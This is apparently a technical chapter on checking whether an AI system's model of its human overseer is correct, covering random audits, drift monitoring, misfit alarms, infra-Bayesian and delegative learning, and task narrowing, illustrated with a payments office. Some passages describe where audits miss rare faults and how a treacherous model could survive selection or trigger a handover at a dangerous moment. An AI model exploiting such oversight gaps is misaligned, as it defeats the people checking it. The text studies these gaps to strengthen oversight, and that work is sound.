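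The score needs a benchmark, because even a perfect model cannot always predict an inconsistent overseer. The company can ask her some questions twice, far enough apart that she doesn't remember her first answer. If she repeats her answer 82% of the time, and her answers are independent draws, the best possible prediction rule is right on between 82% and 90% of requests. A model that is right on 80% is therefore missing some predictable pattern in her answers, and no model could do better than one that is right on 90%.

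### Comparing forecasts with frequencies

If a model gives probabilities, the next test is whether they are calibrated. For example, the overseer should approve about 90% of the requests that the model gives a 90% chance of approval.

A model can pass this test overall and still be dangerous. The one in the previous section correctly predicted 95% approval but ignored which requests were dangerous. The remedy is to split the requests by features the model ignores. Among dangerous requests, that model still predicts 95% approval, but the overseer approves none. If the model were right, the probability of four refusals out of four would be about six in a million, low enough to stand out even if the company had tested 1,000 different features.

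The hard part is thinking of the right feature. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) automates the search with a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that breaks a text's internal representation into a small number of active features. It finds readable features that predict which answer people prefer, without anyone naming them in advance. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that five to ten concepts accounted for much of the preference signal in six data sets. A designer could search a model's errors the same way, but the search could easily miss a feature that matters in only one case in 10,000.

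Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, give a formal test of whether any set of fixed values could have produced a dataset of comparisons between options under a given choice rule, such as the Bradley–Terry formula. They estimate the values from half of the comparisons, then measure how far the choice frequencies in the other half are from the rule's predictions, correcting for chance. To set the threshold for rejecting the rule, they simulate data that follow it and take the level that only 5% of the simulations exceed.

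Researchers applied the test to people's votes on chatbot answers, repeating it with different random splits of the data. The share of splits that exceeded the threshold rose from about 10% with only a few chatbots to about 60% with 21. A formula that describes a few options well can therefore fail as the number of options grows.

The test covers only pairs that people compared, and passing it does not show that the raters share one set of values. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, notes that pairwise choices cannot identify hidden types of rater, which requires rankings of at least three answers. For example, if half the raters rank three answers A-B-C and the other half C-B-A, every pair splits evenly. The Bradley–Terry formula then fits perfectly with three equal rewards, although no rater is indifferent. Full rankings would reveal the two groups, because B would never come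 first.

### Auditing when the models agree

All these tests need decisions by the overseer, including some where the models agree. A random audit collects these decisions by sending her randomly chosen requests, regardless of what the models predict. The system should wait for her answer to each request and record whether it would have acted differently.

The number of audits needed depends on the miss rate they must rule out. If the system would get a share *p* of requests wrong, the chance that N independent audits find no misses is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. This falls below 5% once *p* is above about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So if N audits find no misses, 3/N is a 95% upper bound on the miss rate.

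| Miss rate to rule out | Audits needed with no misses | Working time at 200 requests a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 300 | 1.5 days |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 15 days |
| One in 100,000 | 300,000 | 6 years |
| One in a million | 3 million | 60 years |

A single miss raises the bound from 3/N to about 4.7/N. The calculation also assumes that every disagreement is the system's fault. If the overseer makes random mistakes on 1% of requests, a system that perfectly models her intentions will still disagree with her on 1% of audits. Even if the company knew her error rate exactly, it would need about 27 billion audits to show that the system adds less than one miss in a million.

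Audits therefore cannot certify the very low rates that some of the theorems require, but they are good at catching common faults. If the company audits 1% of requests, about 99 misses will go through for each one it catches. That may be acceptable for small overpayments but not for ten-million-dollar frauds.

Targeting audits can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose that one request in 10,000 involves a changed account number and that all the system's misses are among these. To keep the overall miss rate below one in a million, the company only has to show that the system gets less than 1% of this group wrong, which takes 300 audits instead of three million. But those 300 audits provide no evidence about whether the system misses any of the other 99.99% of requests, and ruling out a miss rate of one in a million there again takes three million random audits.

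*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025), a working paper, analyses a related problem in which human feedback carries information on only a small share of cases, and the learner isn't told whether it points towards the better action or away from it. Suppose the share is 1%, the answers there lean 60 to 40, and the learner must lose at most 1% of what is at stake. By the paper's formulas, a learner with a flag that marks these cases needs about 230 human answers. Without the flag, it needs at least about 4,000. This difference is hard to see in the paper because it counts every case the learner examines, about 23,000 with the flag, and not just the questions it asks.

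Disagreement between validators can flag cases to audit, but it misses cases that all the candidate models get wrong in the same way. A sensible audit plan therefore covers the known risks first and uses the rest of the audits on randomly chosen cases.

### Monitoring for change

The overseer may change, so audits have to continue after the system passes. If the company ran a fresh test every week at the usual 5% significance level, it would have about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changed.

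The inverse-posterior argument behind the harm bound can avoid this problem. Suppose the current model predicts that the overseer approves 90% of routine requests. The company compares it with a rival model that predicts 80%, and tracks the likelihood ratio of the rival to the current model over the audited decisions. If the current model is right, the ratio has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however long the comparison runs. If the overseer's approval rate drops to 80% just as the comparison starts, the ratio typically reaches 20 after about 70 decisions.

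A long period of good fit delays the alarm because evidence builds up against the rival. If the drop comes after 1,000 decisions, the alarm takes about 900 more. Starting a new comparison every month solves this, but the company must raise the threshold to 240 to keep the yearly chance of a false alarm at 5%. A drop at the start of a month then takes about 120 decisions to detect. Makur and Singh prove a similar guarantee for their test, which lets an engineer check the result after every new round of comparisons. Their test also pools old and new data, so it would also be slow to detect a late change.

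### A robot that estimates how well it understands

Some systems run a test of fit while they learn. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, start from the Boltzmann-rational model. Most methods fix its rationality parameter β in advance. Theirs estimates it together with the goal and treats it as a measure of how well the robot can explain the person. If some goal in the class accounts for her behaviour, that goal gets a high β. If none does, β is low for all of them, and the robot can raise a flag. (To make the β values comparable, they give all weight vectors the same length.)

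A payments system that models only invoice amounts might observe the overseer choosing which of two invoices to pay first, where one is always 1,000 dollars larger. If she picks the larger one 90 times in 100, the best-fitting β is 2.2 per 1,000 dollars. If she chooses by invoice age instead, and age is unrelated to amount, she will pick the larger one about half the time, and the best-fitting β will be about zero. When β is zero, every goal predicts the same random behaviour, so her choices no longer change the system's beliefs about her goal. A low β therefore protects the system from learning something false.

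Bobu and colleagues first tested this with 12 people, who guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's goals could involve efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

- When people kept the cup away from the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct goal.
- When they kept it away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, confidence was low for every goal.
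- When a different starting position meant that some paths avoided both the person and the laptop, the robot became confident from some of these demonstrations that the person cared about the laptop.
- When people kept the cup close to the table, they lowered it gradually, whereas the robot's formula favoured lowering it at once. Single demonstrations gave no clear answer, although the robot had the right feature. All 12 together did.

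In a later study, another 12 people corrected the arm by pushing it while it moved. The robot estimated β from how efficient each push was. If a much smaller push would have changed the known features just as much, the person was probably trying to change something else. The lower the probability that its features explained the push, the smaller the robot made its learning step. The researchers calibrated that probability using earlier pushes where they had told people what to correct.

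In two of the four tasks, the robot lacked the feature that people were correcting. In those tasks, estimating β led to significantly better final behaviour than using a fixed β. Detecting the misfit kept the robot from learning the wrong thing from the corrections, but it still did not learn what people wanted. In the other two tasks, the methods did not differ significantly. Participants also reported less unintended learning when the robot estimated β, but their ratings of whether it completed the task and understood what they wanted did not differ significantly.

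How the robot responds to low confidence matters as much as measuring it. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could stop and ask, or in some settings dismiss a correction it can't explain and carry on. Dismissing the correction would be dangerous for a system under safety oversight, because the correction it can't explain may be the most important one.

They also describe two limits of the method. A rich class of goals will often contain one that explains the behaviour fairly well, so the system treats the remaining mismatch as noise. If older invoices tend to be larger, the overseer who chooses by age might pick the larger one 80 times in 100. The system would then infer that she cares about amounts and is slightly careless. Only more varied data, such as large new invoices paired with small old ones, would reveal the error.

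A designer also cannot tell from a low β whether the set of goals or the model of choice is wrong. β can be equally low when the overseer's goal is missing from the class and when the overseer has a listed goal but errs in a pattern that the Boltzmann formula excludes. The designer would have to add features in the first case and change the choice rule in the second.

### A search that ends at the edge of the class

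*Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an alarm and proves a theorem about it. The robot uses model predictive control (MPC), so it plans a short way ahead, takes the first step and plans again. It must learn a safety constraint, which requires a weighted sum of known features to stay below a limit. The robot starts with a box of possible weights and narrows it down using only the direction of human corrections, such as "left" or "up".

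1. The robot plans with the weights at the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining region.
2. The person corrects its movement.
3. The robot discards all weights under which that correction would have made the plan worse.

If there are *r* weights, each cut through the chosen centre removes at least 1/*r* of the remaining volume. If the box contains a ball of weights that the person would accept, and her corrections are right on average, no cut removes any of that ball. The remaining region therefore can't shrink below the ball's volume, which limits how many corrections the robot can need.

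According to the theorem, if the box contains no acceptable weights, the region shrinks to zero volume on the boundary of the box. The proof relies on each correction keeping a convex set, meaning one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The person's true weights lie outside the box but satisfy every correction. If a point well inside the box also satisfied them all, so would everything between that point and the ball around her true weights. Part of that set would lie inside the box and have positive volume, which contradicts the region shrinking to zero volume.

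In a one-dimensional example, the payments system considers limits from zero to 1,000 dollars, but the overseer's limit is 1,500. The system tries 500, then 750, then 875, and the overseer corrects it upward each time, so it keeps approaching 1,000 without settling. Xie and colleagues flag a misfit if any weight is very close to the edge of its range after the maximum number of corrections. In a simulated pendulum task with a box that excluded the true weights, the search moved towards the boundary and stopped after seven corrections.

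The theorem assumes that the true weights lie outside the box but apply to the same features, so it does not cover an overseer who cares about something the features leave out. In an earlier example, the overseer refused a duplicate for 500 dollars, and the learner concluded that her limit was below 500. If she then approves every smaller request, the search settles just under 500, which is well inside the range, so the test flags no problem.

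The check for misspecification can also come too late. Xie and colleagues tested the method with 15 people in two simulated games, one with a drone and one with a robot arm. People succeeded in 89% of trials in each game, with about 16 corrections per success. Both games used 20 weights. With that many weights, an independent calculation from the paper's formula puts the maximum number of corrections at 342 or more, even if the acceptable weights form the largest ball that fits in the box. Trials ended as failures after 25 corrections, so the robot would never have reached the check.

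Human mistakes were the main cause of failure in these studies, because one wrong correction can permanently rule out the right weights. The search may then settle at the boundary created by that correction, which the alarm misses because it lies inside the box. Success could also be misleading. The drone's targets were all above the gate it had to fly through, so people mostly corrected it near the top edge, and it learned that edge accurately but almost nothing about the bottom one. Xie and colleagues expect it to fail if a new target is placed below the gate.

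## How to weaken or replace the assumption

A designer may find that no model fits the overseer, or may be unable to run enough audits to find out. The designer can then add models, use models that leave part of her behaviour open, require her to be safe instead of predictable, make her job easier to predict, or accept a weaker guarantee. Each remedy still relies on some claim about her, and some claims are much easier to check than others.

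### A larger class

If audits show that the overseer refuses duplicates, the designer can add rules about duplicates. This takes little effort and is the right first step whenever audits reveal a clear pattern. It doesn't cover exceptions that nobody has seen yet, so some theorists start with the class of all computable policies instead. The overseer's true policy may then start with almost no prior weight, which makes the bounds very loose.

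The realizability assumption also faces an objection in principle. *Embedded Agency* argues that an AI system cannot hold an exact model of the world it is part of, because the model would have to include the system itself. This also affects how the system models an overseer who watches it and responds to it, since a full account of why she refused an invoice may have to include what the system showed her and why it showed her that.

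*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the problem for AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable model of its environment. AIXI itself is not computable, so if its environment contains another AIXI, no model in its class is correct, and theorems that assume a correct model do not apply. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) defines its agent as an automaton running inside the environment, so the environment always has more capacity than the agent.

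Michael Cohen replies that an imitator has to predict only one person's actions and "can just be bigger than the demonstrator". Demski (2021) disagrees in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, arguing that even a brain with 100 neurons, each with ten meaningful settings, would have 10¹⁰⁰ possible configurations, and the learner would need one model for each to be sure of including an exact copy.

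In the discussion below the post, Demski adds that a learner can drop a good model through bad luck. Suppose a system is learning to imitate Sally. A harmless model, Ted, happens to predict her opinions about flowers well, and a treacherous model, Jerry, happens to predict her opinions about butter well. Then butter becomes important in Sally's life. If Jerry gives each of her butter decisions a 90% probability and Ted gives it 50%, then 24 decisions shift the odds against Ted by a factor of more than a million. The learner may drop Ted and keep only treacherous models.

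Cohen answered that a thorough search would also find a harmless model that knows about butter. Over a finite period, some harmless model would end up the best, and the designer could set the threshold low enough to keep that model throughout. Demski replied that without realizability, the ranking of models can swing without limit. Demski is right as the theory stands, because the inverse-posterior argument covers only the true policy, so the designer cannot calculate a safe threshold.

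Cohen also said that the theory avoids the embedding problem, rather than solving it in general, by assuming that the demonstrator's behaviour does not depend on the computer. Cohen argued that, in practice, the computer is not among the most important causes of that behaviour. This is plausible for a clerk who sees only invoices, but less so for one who reads the system's recommendation first or consults another AI system as large as the imitator.

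A system can sometimes make a correct forecast even if the overseer sees it. Suppose when the system forecasts approval with probability *f*, she approves with probability 1 − *f*. A forecast of 50% is then correct. *Embedded Agency* describes a general method of this kind, called reflective oracles, which give random answers where any definite answer would contradict itself. They let agents that predict one another have correct models in their model classes, but the agents need unlimited computing power.

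### Logical induction

A learner can also have the right model but be unable to compute its predictions. A commenter on Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) gives an example with two functions on networks. One returns the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other, and the other returns the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are very hard to compute in general. But a learner can tell which function it faces by asking for the value on a network where every point is connected to every other. The first function returns the number of points in that network, and the second returns one. Similarly, an imitator could know which policy the overseer follows but be unable to work out what she would do next.

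Uncertainty about what a known computation will output is called logical uncertainty, and standard probability theory has no place for it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, propose a method that treats probabilities as market prices:

1. Each claim is a share that pays one dollar if the claim is true. The learner's probability for the claim is the share's price.
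2. The traders are all the strategies that a computer can carry out in polynomial time, each with a limited budget.
3. On day *n*, the algorithm combines the traders' orders and searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever claims turn out to be true.

The combined trader's gains over all days therefore stay below one dollar, and no single trader can make unlimited profits at limited risk.

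This method needs no correct model because a trader can bet on one pattern and ignore everything else, while a Bayesian model must assign a probability to every observation. The paper covers logical claims, but suppose a similar market priced claims about the overseer. If it always priced "she will approve this duplicate" at 90 cents, a trader that sold the share every time would earn 90 cents on each refusal. If she kept refusing, those profits would grow without limit, so the price has to fall, even if no trader can predict her other decisions. Prices also cannot swing forever, as the ranking of Ted and Jerry can, because a trader could keep buying low and selling high.

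Garrabrant and colleagues call their logical induction algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses computing power inefficiently and does not choose actions. They also prove that no computable function can bound how long a logical inductor takes to become nearly certain of each provable claim, since such a function could be used to decide which claims are provable. The logical induction criterion rules out only unlimited trading profits, so a market could misprice ten rare frauds and still satisfy it. Logical induction shows that good reasoning without realizability is possible in principle, but an engineer cannot use it to certify a system by a given date.

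### Models that leave part of the world open

*Infra-Bayesianism*, a framework developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, keeps the model class but requires less of each model, which gives a set of probability distributions instead of one. Reality may follow any distribution in the set and switch between them at any time. A model can therefore be precise about invoices and leave completely open how the overseer reacts to unusual ones.

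*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) describes a household robot for which this would be useful. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but the people around it may react to its earlier behaviour in ways that are hard to predict, so describing them requires a set of distributions.

In their framework, a model M assigns each action a convex set M(a) of distributions over what the system may observe next. The value of an action is its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set:

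f(a) = min E[reward], over all distributions in M(a).

Regret over T rounds is T times the value of the best action, minus the system's expected total reward. Realizability now requires only that the true probabilities always stay inside the sets of some model in the class. Several models can be true at once, and the system has to do well by the standard of each of them.

Suppose the payments system can pay an invoice or ask the overseer. Paying an invoice she would approve earns 1 point, paying one she would refuse costs 4, and asking earns 0.2. She reviews all payments each evening, so the system always learns what she would have decided. If she approves with probability *p*, paying is worth 5*p* − 4. A cautious model makes a claim only about routine requests:

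| Request | Her approval rate, according to the model | Worst-case value of paying | Value of asking | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine | Between 85% and 95% | 0.25 | 0.2 | Pay |
| Changed account number | Anything from 0% to 100% | −4 | 0.2 | Ask |

Now suppose the first 10,000 requests with changed account numbers are honest, and she approves them all. Fraudsters then start sending such requests, and she refuses every one from then on. A Bayesian learner that assumes a fixed but unknown approval rate, with every rate equally likely at first, is by then so confident of her approval that it pays about 1,900 fraudulent requests before it starts asking her. The cautious model remains true throughout, and a system that uses only this model pays none of them.

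Such a system also must ask about all 10,000 honest requests. The designer could add a bolder model in which the overseer approves at least 95% of requests with changed account numbers. The system would then pay during the honest period. Five refusals in a row would be strong evidence against the bolder model, however long the honest period had lasted, because the model gives each refusal at most a 5% chance. The system would pay about five frauds instead of 1,900. The regret guarantee allows this because it limits the total loss, not the number of disasters. If even one such payment is unacceptable, the designer has to leave the bolder model out.

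Worst-case evaluation also helps against an opponent who chooses the questions. In an example from Gelb, an agent called Omega has two yes-or-no questions and picks one to ask. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian, thinks the odds are good and bets. But Omega can predict Bob's answers and, whenever possible, picks a question he will get wrong. Bob wins only when he is right about both questions, which happens a quarter of the time, so he loses an average of 47.5 cents per round. An infra-Bayesian considers every way Omega might choose, sees that betting loses money in the worst case, and declines. A fraudster who has studied the payments system could exploit it in much the same way.

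The designer still has to get the ranges right, because wider ranges make a model more likely to be true but less useful. If the overseer approves only 80% of routine requests on Friday afternoons, the cautious model is false. Widening its range to include 80% would make it true, but the worst-case value of paying would fall to zero, so the system would ask about every routine request.

The regret bounds have improved. For tasks divided into episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, Appel and Kosoy prove that regret over T episodes grows at most as H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithms. With ten steps, ten states and two actions, and unstated constants set to one, the bound on average regret falls to 1% of H after about 20 million episodes, compared with 20 billion under the previous bound. For robust linear bandits, a simpler setting, they reduce the bound's dependence on the dimension of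 the model class from quadratic to linear. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) is an earlier treatment of bandits with sets of distributions.

However, their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order √T in the episodic setting. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) addresses computational efficiency for bandits. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports that infra-Bayesian agents do better than classical ones on worst-case robustness, the criterion they are designed for.

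The framework also gives little protection against irreversible harm. A model's constraints must hold in every round, whatever the system did before. If one payment could ruin the company, a true model would have to allow for ruin in every later round, so the worst-case value used as the comparator would be low. Infra-Bayesian methods therefore suit settings where the company can recover from each mistake and knows which parts of the overseer's behaviour it can predict.

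### An advisor who is safe but not always right

Where mistakes are irreversible, a designer can rely on the overseer's caution. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, studies an agent that can act or delegate a step to an advisor. A *trap* is a state that permanently lowers the reward the agent can achieve. The advisor must be "ε-sane", which means that in every state she

- never takes an action that leads into a trap;
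- takes an action that is best in the long run with probability greater than ε.

The second condition is weak. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* explains that a previous result in a related setting required an advisor whose most likely action was the best one.

Suppose the overseer refuses every fraudulent invoice but also refuses half of the honest ones at random. She is sane for any ε below one half. A perfect imitator would also refuse half of the honest invoices, and Plaut and colleagues' agents are guaranteed only to do about as well as she does. Kosoy's agent can learn to pay all the honest invoices, because its regret is measured against the best possible policy.

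Sanity replaces the assumption that the human is good, but not the assumption that she is in the model class. The agent starts with N hypotheses, each combining a theory of how the world responds to actions with a policy for the advisor, and one of them must be correct. It then works as follows:

1. It draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps.
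2. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking that action in the current state. If not, it delegates.
3. It updates its beliefs after every step and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

If the true hypothesis is still on the list, an action that passes the check is one the advisor might really take, so it cannot lead into a trap. This inference fails if the true hypothesis was never on the list. Every listed hypothesis might then allow for her approving a changed account number when she never would, and the agent could pay without asking.

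The word "never" also makes the definition of sanity strict. If the overseer mistakenly approves a ruinous payment even once in a million times, she is not sane and the theorem does not apply. An agent with an accurate model of her slips might then treat that payment as safe every time, because the check only tests whether her probability of approving it is zero. But a loss of any size does not count as a trap if the company can eventually make it up.

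The theorem also requires finite numbers of states and actions, a known reward function, and an advisor whose choices depend only on the current state. The agent's loss, as a share of the maximum reward, shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the planning horizon, and the number of delegations grows in proportion to that root. The constants are large, though. Suppose there are ten hypotheses and two actions, ε is 0.1, a repairable mistake loses about one step's reward, and the theorem's unstated constant is one. The bound on the loss then falls to 10% only at a horizon of about 550 billion steps. Doubling the number of hypotheses makes that horizon about 80 times longer.

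This approach suits tasks with few, well-understood situations and an advisor who is reliably cautious but often inefficient. It is poorly suited to a system that creates situations its advisor has never seen, because she may not recognise a ruinous action in them.

### A job that a small class can describe

The designer can also change what the human does instead of changing the algorithm. The company can ask the overseer to decide whether to pay based on four recorded facts: whether the supplier is on file, whether the account number has changed, whether a delivery record matches, and whether the company has already paid this invoice. These facts have only 16 combinations, so a class containing all 65,536 possible rules is small enough to use. If she is consistent and relies only on these facts, her policy must be in the class, and her answers for the 16 combinations determine it completely.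 With 30 facts there would be over a billion combinations, far too many to learn her policy this way.

Narrowing her task this way limits what she can report. If a supplier's email sounds wrong, she can't record that under any of the four facts. The company can give her an extra button for "something else is wrong", but that protects only the requests she sees. To predict when she would have pressed it on the others, the system would need the kind of model that the company was trying to avoid.

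Written rules help most when a machine can check whether they apply. The company might let the system act alone only when the supplier is on file, the account number is unchanged and the sum is below $1,000, and send everything else to the overseer. The system then needs no model of her for the exceptions. If the rules cover 95% of 200 daily requests, she still decides ten a day. A fraud could still satisfy all the rules, so the company has to check the rules as well as the system's compliance with them.

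A majority vote among several overseers can be more predictable than one overseer's answer. If each of five overseers gives her usual answer 90% of the time, independently of the others, and they all have the same usual answers, the majority gives that answer 99.1% of the time. This brings the panel closer to the deterministic mentor that some theorems assume, but it requires five times the labour.

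A panel can also make it harder for a system to infer goals. Even if every member has a consistent ranking, the panel's majority votes can favor A over B, B over C, and C over A. One overseer's choices can form the same cycle when her ranking changes from day to day. A panel therefore suits imitators and systems that rely on verdicts better than systems that look for a single goal.

Debate protocols narrow the judge's question for similar reasons, and some also tolerate a limited share of wrong answers. In every version, the company gives up some of the overseer's judgement to gain predictability, so it should compare how much fraud she catches before and after the change.

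### A graded guarantee with abstention

If the model class still excludes the overseer, the designer can let the system stop when it is unsure and accept a guarantee that weakens as the misspecification level Δ grows. Selective imitation takes this approach, with bounds proportional to the square root of Δ. SafeBayes gives each observation less weight, which can keep a Bayesian learner from becoming confident too quickly but cannot add a missing model to the class.

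Appel and Kosoy point out that graded bounds in reinforcement learning typically require the model to be a good approximation in every state, whereas realistic approximations often fail outside particular regions. For example, a model that is accurate on ordinary invoices may be useless on those with changed account numbers. A Δ measured over the worst kind of request would then be too large for the bound to be informative.

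Stopping also has to be safe. Demski gave the example of a self-driving car that hands control to a human just when it needs to swerve. A treacherous model could cause this, because it can trigger a request for help by disagreeing with the other models. Cohen replied that such a model would be identified and dropped after one bad prediction, so it could do little more than determine when the request happens. For cars, Cohen suggested warning a human driver in a simulator a few seconds ahead, though false alarms would increase the number of requests. Demski doubted that this would stop a capable adversary.

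In a payments office, stopping usually only delays an invoice. The main limit is the overseer's time. If the system handles 10,000 requests a day and she can answer 200, it can stop on at most 2% of them. If a new kind of invoice raises the stopping rate to 10%, her backlog grows by 800 requests a day, and the company will be tempted to loosen the rule just when the system is least reliable.

The company can also limit the harm from each error without modelling anyone. If the bank refuses any payment above 1,000 dollars that lacks the overseer's signature, a wrong payment by the system costs at most 1,000 dollars. Many small payments can still add up, so a daily limit is useful as well.

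### Choosing between the remedies

A designer can combine these remedies. For a payments office, the most practical start is to narrow the system's authority with rules that software can check, add models for the exceptions that audits reveal, and let the system stop on any other exception. These steps need no new learning theory, and the office can test most of them with ordinary records. Sets of distributions and sane advisors address deeper problems, but for most real tasks their existing theorems require either too much computation or too short a list of hypotheses.

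| Remedy | What it still assumes about the human | Main cost | When to choose it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larger class | Her policy is in the class, with enough prior weight | More data and queries, and extreme computation for all programs | Audits show a clear missing pattern, and the system has little influence on her |
| Logical induction | No complete model of her has to be correct | Impractical computation, and no computable deadline for convergence | As a theoretical standard, not a working system |
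| Sets of distributions | Her behaviour stays within the ranges of some model | Cautious actions, and no efficient general algorithm | Part of her behaviour is predictable, and mistakes are recoverable |
| Sane advisor | She never takes a ruinous action, sometimes takes the best one, and has a policy on a finite list | Very long horizons, and few states and hypotheses | A small, well-understood task with a cautious advisor |
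| Narrower job | She uses only the recorded facts, or the rules cover the cases the system handles alone | Some of her judgement is lost, or more people are needed | The company controls the work and can check the rules |
| Graded guarantee with abstention | The best model is close to her in the theorem's own measure, and she can take over | Weaker bounds, and work for her whenever the system stops | Delay is cheap, and the company can cap the harm from one error |
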